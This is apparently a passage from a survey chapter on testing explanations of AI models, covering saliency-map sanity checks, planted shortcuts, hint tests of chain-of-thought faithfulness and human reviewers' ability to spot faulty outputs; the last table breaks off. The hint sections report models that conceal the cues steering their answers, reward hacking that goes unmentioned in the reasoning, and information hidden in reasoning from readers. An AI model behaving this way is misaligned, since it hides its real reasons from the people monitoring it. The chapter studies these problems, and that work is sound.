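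Their main test was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the link between a pattern and a label with the *odds ratio*:

OR = odds of the label when the pattern is present ÷ odds of the label when it is absent

In the training data, the word "never" had an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction". If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions (odds of 1 to 2), about 59% of the pairs with it would be. Ravuru and Srivastava kept only patterns whose link to a label was statistically significant in two separate parts of the data.

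Such a link shows that a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it. They therefore looked at examples that contained a pattern but had a correct label other than the one linked to it, and kept the patterns for which the model still predicted the linked label too often. Then they made counterfactual edits. One language model rewrote an example to remove the pattern, the short program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the correct label had not changed.

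Suppose the first sentence is "The museum is closed on Mondays" and the second is "The museum never opens on Mondays". The second follows from the first. An edit might change it to "The museum stays shut on Mondays", which removes "never" and keeps the answer. The measure of interest is

Δp = probability of the associated label after the edit − probability before it

If the model's probability for "contradiction" fell from 40% to 15%, Δp would be −25 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as a shortcut if the average drop was statistically significant and larger than a set minimum.

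Ten patterns passed the statistical stage. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models. The confirmed patterns included word overlap between the two sentences, a shortcut that researchers had already found by hand. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same examples. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, affected neither model, although its odds ratio of 10 would have made it look like one of the worst problems to a reviewer who judged by the training data alone.

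Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to two collections of film reviews. In each, it found ten words or phrases strongly linked to the label, but there were enough examples to test only five in one collection and eight in the other. None counted as a shortcut, which they expected because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the task is about. This does not show that the model ignored those words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and the rest of the text still gave it enough information to predict the label. They tested only one model, with one training run.

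A third test used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six of the patterns contained words for demographic groups, and these covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight groups that annotators had recorded in the data. A simpler search for single words strongly linked to toxicity returned only insults and found none of the eight groups.

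In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the method usually removed them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them. In the toxicity test, one of the ten patterns no longer passed for BERT when the edits removed it alone. The method can find only shortcuts that can be written as true-or-false rules about the text, which excludes shortcuts such as a writing style or a general topic. On one set of human preference judgements, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. There may have been no shortcut to find, or only shortcuts that such rules cannot describe.

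### When the expected reasons are incomplete

All of the overlap scores measure agreement with people, who may leave out valid evidence. A model that relies on such evidence will get a low score for a good decision. This could have happened even with the handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on its left, but the expected region contained only the white strokes. This may explain some of the 30% of cases in which the sound network's brightest pixel was not on the digit.

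Bang and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained three copies of the smile classifier on the same balanced pictures and recorded how often the map's brightest pixel fell in each part of the face.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

A check that accepted only the mouth would pass A and reject B, although B was almost as accurate. B may well have used valid evidence, because smiling lifts the cheeks and deepens the folds beside the nose, and Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to separate these from the nose itself. The researchers did not test this by editing the pictures.

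Bang and colleagues recommend scoring a model against every explanation that people would accept, which is how they discovered the difference between A and B. However, each added explanation makes the check easier to pass. All three classifiers scored at least 99% on the skin region, which covers most of the face. A region wide enough to include every valid clue may also include the shortcuts.

It also helps to compare models with each other rather than with a fixed standard. Bolaños and colleagues tested this with synthetic drum recordings where they knew the position of every kick. A kick is loud at the start and then fades, so the expected stretches included near-silence that the classifier probably did not need. When they kept only the first quarter of a second of each stretch, the best explanation method's score rose to almost 1, but the order of the methods stayed the same. This suggests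 that comparisons may still hold when the expected regions are too wide, but it does not address the harder form of the problem, where evidence lies outside those regions. Bolaños and colleagues say that other models and datasets still need testing.

A more convincing reply is that a low score should prompt an investigation. Pahde and colleagues note that in medicine an unusual group of maps can reflect valid reasoning that the model seldom needs, so experts should examine it before anyone calls it a fault. A counterfactual edit can then establish whether the model depends on the unexpected feature, and images from another hospital can show whether the feature still predicts the disease there. Treating the list of expected reasons as final would be more harmful if developers also trained the model to match it, because they would be discouraging it from using good evidence that the experts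 had forgotten.

These tests cannot show whether the feature is legitimate, because that depends on the system's purpose. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion. The ink shows that a doctor was worried, so it might predict cancer in many hospitals. But the output of a classifier that relied on the ink would reflect the doctor's suspicion rather than the appearance of the lesion, so it would be of little use to a patient whom no doctor had seen.

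Experts may agree that certain features should not count as evidence even if they cannot list all those that should. For example, few radiologists would defend a hospital marker as evidence of pneumonia. Checking an explanation against a list of excluded features avoids penalising valid evidence that nobody thought of, and a reviewer can score each item directly, as Bang and colleagues did with the coloured square. But the list covers only shortcuts that someone has already imagined, and nobody would have included the blue padding around the aeroplanes before the clustering found it.

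## Testing whether an explanation shows the model's real reasons

When an attribution map is brightest outside the expected region, the classifier may have relied on the wrong evidence, or it may have relied on the right evidence and the map is inaccurate. A map can also highlight the expected region when the classifier relied on something else. Overlap scores cannot distinguish these cases because they measure how closely the map matches the region people consider relevant, not whether it shows what the classifier used.

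### Four combinations of model and explanation

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a picture that a classifier labelled "bird". The table adapts this example.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the bird** | The map highlights the bird, and the viewer is right to trust the model | The map highlights the background, and the viewer distrusts a sound model |
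| **Model relies on the background** | The map highlights the background, and the viewer may blame either the model or the map | The map highlights the bird, and the viewer trusts a faulty model |

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, someone who judges an explanation by how plausible it looks reaches the correct conclusion only in the top left case. That is slightly strict, since a viewer who blames the model in the bottom left case is also right. But the viewer cannot know this, because a sound model with an unfaithful map could produce the same picture. The table also simplifies, because an unfaithful map can highlight anything, including the bird when the model did use the bird.

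It is safest to test an explanation method before interpreting its maps. Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so testers create situations where they know part of the answer. They can destroy what the model has learned, remove the evidence a map ranks highest, or train a model to use a shortcut they have chosen.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used the fact that a network with random weights has learned nothing. A map that explains what a network learned should therefore change when random numbers replace its weights. Their test works as follows:

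1. Compute a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Repeat this one layer at a time until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the simplest case, a model computes f(x) = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. Its gradient map consists of the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, so changing the weights changes the map.

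Adebayo and colleagues also trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, but it could only guess on new pictures. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after a network has trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did the same. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. A clear outline of a bird in such a map is therefore not evidence that the network used the bird.

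Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method compares the picture x with a blank baseline x̄:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

S is the network's output, and the integral averages the gradient over pictures between the blank and the real one. The bird's shape stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But when they included the sign of each score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The shape persists because the factor (x − x̄) copies the picture into the map. For example, if the picture is a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero, whatever the network has learned.

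Some of the maps described earlier may have the same weakness. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input. The shape of a horse in such a map is weak evidence that the network used the horse. The evidence for the photographer's tag was stronger because cutting and pasting the tag changed the classifier's output.

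*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the result for Guided Backpropagation and argues that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains one object, a map may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the check, as plain gradients did.

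The randomisation test also sets a low standard. It can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot confirm that a map identifies the right evidence. A method that produced meaningless speckles from the network's weights would pass, because new weights would produce new speckles.

### Deleting and inserting the highest-scored parts

A deletion test checks a map's ranking against the model's behaviour. If a map correctly ranks the pixels by importance, removing the top ones should quickly lower the classifier's confidence:

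1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top 10% with grey or a blur, and record the classifier's probability for its original label.
3. Continue with the next 10%, and so on.
4. Average the probabilities, and compare the result with the average for pixels removed in random order.

Suppose a classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.90. As the tester removes the pixels the map ranks highest in four steps, the probability falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, for an average of 0.34 including the starting value. When the tester removes random pixels instead, it falls to 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, for an average of 0.72. The pixels the map ranks highest therefore matter more to the classifier than random ones. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is good.

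These tests do not need a list of expected reasons. If a classifier relies on a hospital marker, a map that ranks the marker first is faithful and will score well, even though a radiologist would object to the reason.

The result of a deletion test can still mislead, because a picture with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data and the holes themselves may lower the classifier's confidence. Comparing with random deletion only partly corrects for this, since one large hole can affect a classifier differently from many small ones. Deletion can also miss evidence that has a substitute. If a marker and a cloudy lung are each enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia, removing only one may not change the result. Insertion can reveal both, because adding either to a blank picture would raise the predicted probability of pneumonia.

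### Planting a shortcut

A developer can also train a model to use a known shortcut and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to a single class of training pictures. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on those of children who had not reached puberty.

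The researchers first confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the feature to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and measuring how often the model switched to the associated class. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature.

They then measured the visual similarity of attribution maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results below are for the tag on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

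| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an X-ray without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a visible shortcut when the tester knows to include it in the picture. The second row shows that the maps also highlight the tag for a model that ignores it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. With dog photographs, the plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal map for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

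The last row represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. Guided Backpropagation's maps support this most clearly because they looked very similar for the two models. The maps from the other methods differed more, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and a difference between maps of untagged X-rays would not point to a missing tag. For the blurred background, every method did poorly at revealing the shortcut, even when the tester knew about it.

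Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on concepts that the user lists, such as a tag or a clinical feature. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the user listed them, but not the blur, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the shortcut was not on the list, the scores for the other concepts did not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. The other method, which ranks training examples by their influence on an output, also required the tester to know the shortcut and choose pictures that contained it.

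A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, gave a similar result. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
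|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made participants less confident in the faulty model, but only those who had received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected it.

#### Methods differ

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner were more optimistic in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, after adding a feature to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The feature was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the feature in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 at 100%.

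Sun and colleagues used only test images in which adding or removing the confounding feature changed the prediction, so the feature was known to matter. They measured confounder sensitivity as the share of the feature's pixels that were in the top 10% of the map's pixels. They say this share should be 0 when a classifier has not learned the shortcut, but a random map would average 0.10. They also checked whether the map changed when the prediction did.

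SHAP estimates how much each block of the image contributes to the prediction. It worked extremely well for the tag, which was small enough to fit inside one block, but worked poorly for the vertical lines. Guided Backpropagation gave similar sensitivity scores whether or not the classifier relied on the feature. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to predict from its own attribution maps, gave the most balanced results and was the only method that made the vertical lines easy for a person to see.

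These findings are more compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Sun and colleagues knew where each feature was and scored that region directly, so they showed that some methods can confirm a suspected shortcut. They did not test whether someone who did not suspect a shortcut would notice it, and they recommend studies with people as the next step.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses information theory to measure how well explanations distinguish models that depend on a spurious feature from models that don't. It found that explanations often contained substantial information about this dependence that people often could not perceive. A program that compares many maps, such as the clustering method that found the padding around aeroplanes, might therefore detect a dependence that a person looking at single maps would miss.

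### Describing an image classifier's reasons in words

A map can show that an image classifier used a bird's wing, but not whether it used the wing's colour or shape. Some methods therefore describe the classifier's reasons in words. Many of them use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to find phrases that fit the picture, but a phrase can fit without having affected the classifier.

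Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, instead measure each phrase's effect on the classifier. Their method, FaithTrace, has four steps:

1. A language model and a vision-language model propose phrases that might explain the label.
2. A simple mapping, learned from pictures, connects the classifier's internal features with those of CLIP.
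3. For each phrase, the method finds the direction in which the classifier's features would have to move to match the phrase better.
4. It moves the features slightly in that direction and records how much the score for the label rises.

If z is the classifier's list of features for a picture, v is the direction for a phrase and g<sub>c</sub> is the score for label c, the influence of the phrase is

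I = g<sub>c</sub>(z + εv) − g<sub>c</sub>(z)

where ε is a small number. For a picture of a brambling, a small finch, two earlier methods produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which could apply to many birds. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage", which is distinctive of the species.

Yamauchi and colleagues also adapted deletion and insertion to phrases, by moving the features towards a phrase for insertion and away from it for deletion. Covering part of the picture would not work well, because "snake body" and "scaly texture" refer to almost the same pixels, and a relation between two objects has no region of its own.

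For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the top phrase lowered the score for the label in 3.6% of cases with FaithTrace, compared with 25.4% and 39.0% with the earlier methods and 85.5% with random phrases. This comparison favours FaithTrace because the method chooses phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. The test with larger steps is somewhat more independent, but it uses the same directions and the same mapping to CLIP.

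A high influence score also does not show that the feature was in the picture. "Orange plumage" could raise the brambling score for a picture of a grey bird, because the influence score measures what would happen if the features moved towards "orange plumage". A tester would still need to change the colour in the picture and see whether the label changed.

### The hint test for written explanations

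FaithTrace describes a classifier from outside, whereas a language model can write its own explanation. Testers can check such an explanation by adding a cue to the question:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

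The *disclosure rate* is

cases in which the answer changed and the explanation mentions the hint ÷ all cases in which the answer changed

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. When told that a professor believes the answer is D, the model chooses D and justifies it with an argument about chemical bonds that doesn't mention the professor. If the professor's opinion caused the change, the explanation leaves out a reason that determined the answer. Some answers may change just because text was added, so it would help to also test the question with irrelevant text added.

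Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

Later tests used *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

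#### Results for newer open models

Young used the same six categories of hint to test 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One category of hint reordered the options so that a wrong answer came first. This added no text that an explanation could mention, so the main results cover only the other five categories.

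These hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words, then passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table ranks the models by Claude Sonnet 4's figures, shown in the last column.

| Model | Disclosure according to the second procedure | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
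|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

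DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, but this does not show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure. The online service that provided the model may also have updated it.

The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in disclosure rates. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are the same size, but their rates differed by about 25 percentage points. Longer reasoning did not consistently raise disclosure rates. OLMo-3-7B-Think produced the most text, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but ranked tenth, while GPT-OSS-120B produced 951 tokens and ranked second.

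Models also disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. They disclosed a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time, and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The rates were 69.9% for an answer key in the question's metadata, 77.7% for information about an automated grader, and 79.4% for a key obtained through unauthorised access. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also reports that the position and form of a cue affect faithfulness.

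#### What counts as disclosure

The two judging procedures disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 put disclosure at 53.9%, and the second procedure put it at 97.3%. The second procedure counted any explanation with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An explanation could mention the professor, present the answer as worked out independently and still arrive at the professor's answer. Whether that is honest depends on whether disclosure means mentioning a hint or admitting its influence.

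*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods of judging disclosure to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale words gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%, the search followed by the panel gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave 69.7%. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same hints and judging method.

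The result also depends on which text the tester examines. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. However, the models were told to select one option, so their answers may omit the hint simply because they are short. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer may not learn that the hint influenced it.

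#### Other kinds of influence

How often a model discloses a hint may depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that uses only harmful hints could therefore overestimate how often a model discloses what influences it in ordinary use.

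*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested models by inserting thoughts directly into their reasoning, such as the thought that the model should avoid Lincoln. The inserted thoughts reliably changed the models' answers. The models' explanations almost never disclosed extreme thoughts. They disclosed plausible ones more often, but disclosure was still limited for most models.

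A tester can also alter a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to the reasoning of Claude models. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the written steps. But reasoning that affects the answer can still omit other influences on it.

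### Correlating mentions with influence

A model can raise its disclosure rate by mentioning as much as possible. An explanation that repeated the entire question would disclose every hint without showing which parts mattered. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel and colleagues (2025) use a score that also counts mentions of words that had no effect.

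The tester inserts a word into the input, checks whether the model's answer changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the word. After many insertions, there are four counts:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed** | a | b |
| **Answer did not change** | c | d |

The correlation between influence and mention is

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

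A score of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 means that whether they mention a word is unrelated to whether it changed the answer. An earlier version of the score uses changes in the model's probabilities, so it can detect influences too small to change the answer.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions, 100 of which change the answer. The table compares three invented models.

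| Model | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes very long explanations | 95 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 0.00 |
| Writes moderately long explanations | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.28 |
| Writes short explanations | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 0.39 |

The first model has the highest disclosure rate, but it mentions 95% of all inserted words, influential or not. The third has the highest correlation but leaves out 70% of the influential words. A single score cannot determine how much detail an explanation should contain, since a doctor who wants to know every factor behind a recommendation might still prefer the second model.

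Siegel and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more faithful by this kind of measure. When they compared models with and without training to follow instructions, differences in verbosity could often account for differences in faithfulness. Instruction training often shifted the balance between including influential words and leaving out irrelevant ones, without clearly improving both. The trend with size differs from Young's result, but the two studies measured different things, and Young's models came from nine families with different training methods.

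Both tests can detect only influences that the tester inserts. They reveal little about how a model processes an ordinary question.

### An explanation of addition that the model did not use

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of such a gap in 2025, in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that also described its features for familiar names. They asked the model to add 36 and 59 and traced the features that contributed to its answer, 95. The model combined two parallel routes instead of carrying a digit from one column to the next, as children learn to do at school. One route estimated the total, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5.

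When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct, but it did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to do addition through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the computation, so a mismatch between them need not be an attempt to deceive.

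A hint test would not have revealed the difference, because there was no hint to disclose. An expert comparing the explanation with the expected reasons would have found that they matched fully. Researchers had to examine the model's internal features, which takes much more work than reading an explanation. Their tracing method also relies on a simplified copy of the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) aims to make such checks easier by putting the model's internal computation into words, which a tester could compare with its written reasoning.

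### Whether an incomplete explanation is still useful

Some researchers argue that these tests set too high a standard for monitoring. Young attributes to Baker and colleagues a distinction between reasoning that perfectly mirrors a model's computation and reasoning that merely correlates with behaviour that matters for safety. A monitor needs only the second. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a reviewer can act on this without knowing every step of its internal computation. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expressed the same view in the title of a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for step-by-step reasoning.)

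The medical test without images gives some support to this view. Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning often mentioned that the image was missing, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped many of the model's invented melanoma diagnoses.

A model's admission that it used an improper hint is stronger evidence than its failure to mention one. Suppose a model relies on such a hint in 30 of 100 answers, discloses it in 40% of those cases, and never claims to have used a hint when it did not. A reviewer would find 12 of the 30 cases, but 18 of the other 88 answers would still rely on the hint. If an answer contained no admission, the chance that the hint influenced it would fall only from 30% to about 20%, so the reviewer could not treat it as safe.

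The usefulness of the written reasoning also depends on the task. A model can adopt a professor's answer to a multiple-choice question without mentioning the professor in its reasoning. It could add two small numbers without writing out steps, but for a long calculation it may need them to keep track of intermediate results, so those steps are more likely to contain the real working.

Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Young reports that Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward, and found that the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can also encode information in their reasoning that human readers cannot interpret. A developer who monitors a model through its written reasoning would therefore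 have to repeat the tests after further training, and include the kinds of misconduct the monitor is supposed to catch.

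## Whether human reviewers notice biased or false outputs

Organisations often rely on a person to catch the faults that automated checks miss. For example, a doctor reads a model's diagnosis before treating the patient, and a recruiter reads a model's recommendations about candidates before inviting anyone to an interview. Such review protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a faulty output and is willing to reject it.

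### Review as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from their *response bias*, which is how readily they object when something looks wrong. For example, two radiologists may notice the same faint sign of an error in an AI report, but only one may think it worth an objection.

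Two rates describe a reviewer's performance:

hit rate = faulty outputs the reviewer objects to ÷ all faulty outputs

false alarm rate = sound outputs the reviewer objects to ÷ all sound outputs

Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% reads 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are faulty. The reviewer catches 35 faulty outputs and misses 15, but also objects to 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 35 of the 130 objections, or 27%, are right.

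This reviewer makes the correct decision on 890 outputs (35 faulty and 855 sound), an accuracy of 89%. Someone who approved everything without reading it would score 95%. According to the entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with response bias. The theory separates them as follows:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

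c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In these formulas, z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, d′ is sensitivity, and c is response bias. The reviewer in the example has d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81 and c ≈ 0.38. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval. The formulas assume that the evidence of a fault follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for faulty ones.

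The table compares this reviewer with three others who read the same 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewer | d′ | False alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 1.81 | 2% | 20 of 50 | 19 | 51% |
| The reviewer in the example | 1.81 | 10% | 35 of 50 | 95 | 27% |
| Quick to object | 1.81 | 20% | 42 of 50 | 190 | 18% |
| Better at recognising faults | 2.50 | 10% | 44 of 50 | 95 | 32% |

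If a manager tells staff to be more suspicious, the reviewer in the example may only become like the one who is quick to object, catching seven more faults but raising 95 more false alarms. Better evidence or more expertise could increase d′, so that reviewers catch more faults without extra false alarms.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but a reviewer needs a standard of fairness to detect them. If a model recommends a man over an equally qualified woman, that single choice is weak evidence of bias. A reviewer could find a pattern by comparing selection rates across a hundred vacancies.

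### Spotting a shortcut in an explanation

The best-known success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled a picture "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

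The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier was wrong about a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing an attribution map for each picture as an explanation.

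| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust is hard to interpret because every participant judged a faulty classifier. The experiment therefore could not measure how often students would distrust a sound one, and the explanations might have made them suspicious of any classifier. The rise in the number who mentioned snow is better evidence that the explanations helped, since general suspicion would not lead students to mention snow in particular. But no control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow on a second look.

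Another experiment in the same paper avoided response bias by making people choose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied on accidental features such as authors' names, and scored 94.0% on test data from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the other after removing many of those features, and it scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two side by side and were generally good at picking the one that would work better in practice, which was the one with the lower test score.

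A reviewer in a hospital or a bank usually has no second model for comparison. The fault in both experiments was also easy to recognise, since anyone can see snow and knows it is not part of a wolf. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, which used dog breeds, explanations lowered participants' confidence in a faulty model, but most did not reject it.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a much larger test, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

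Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of those six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
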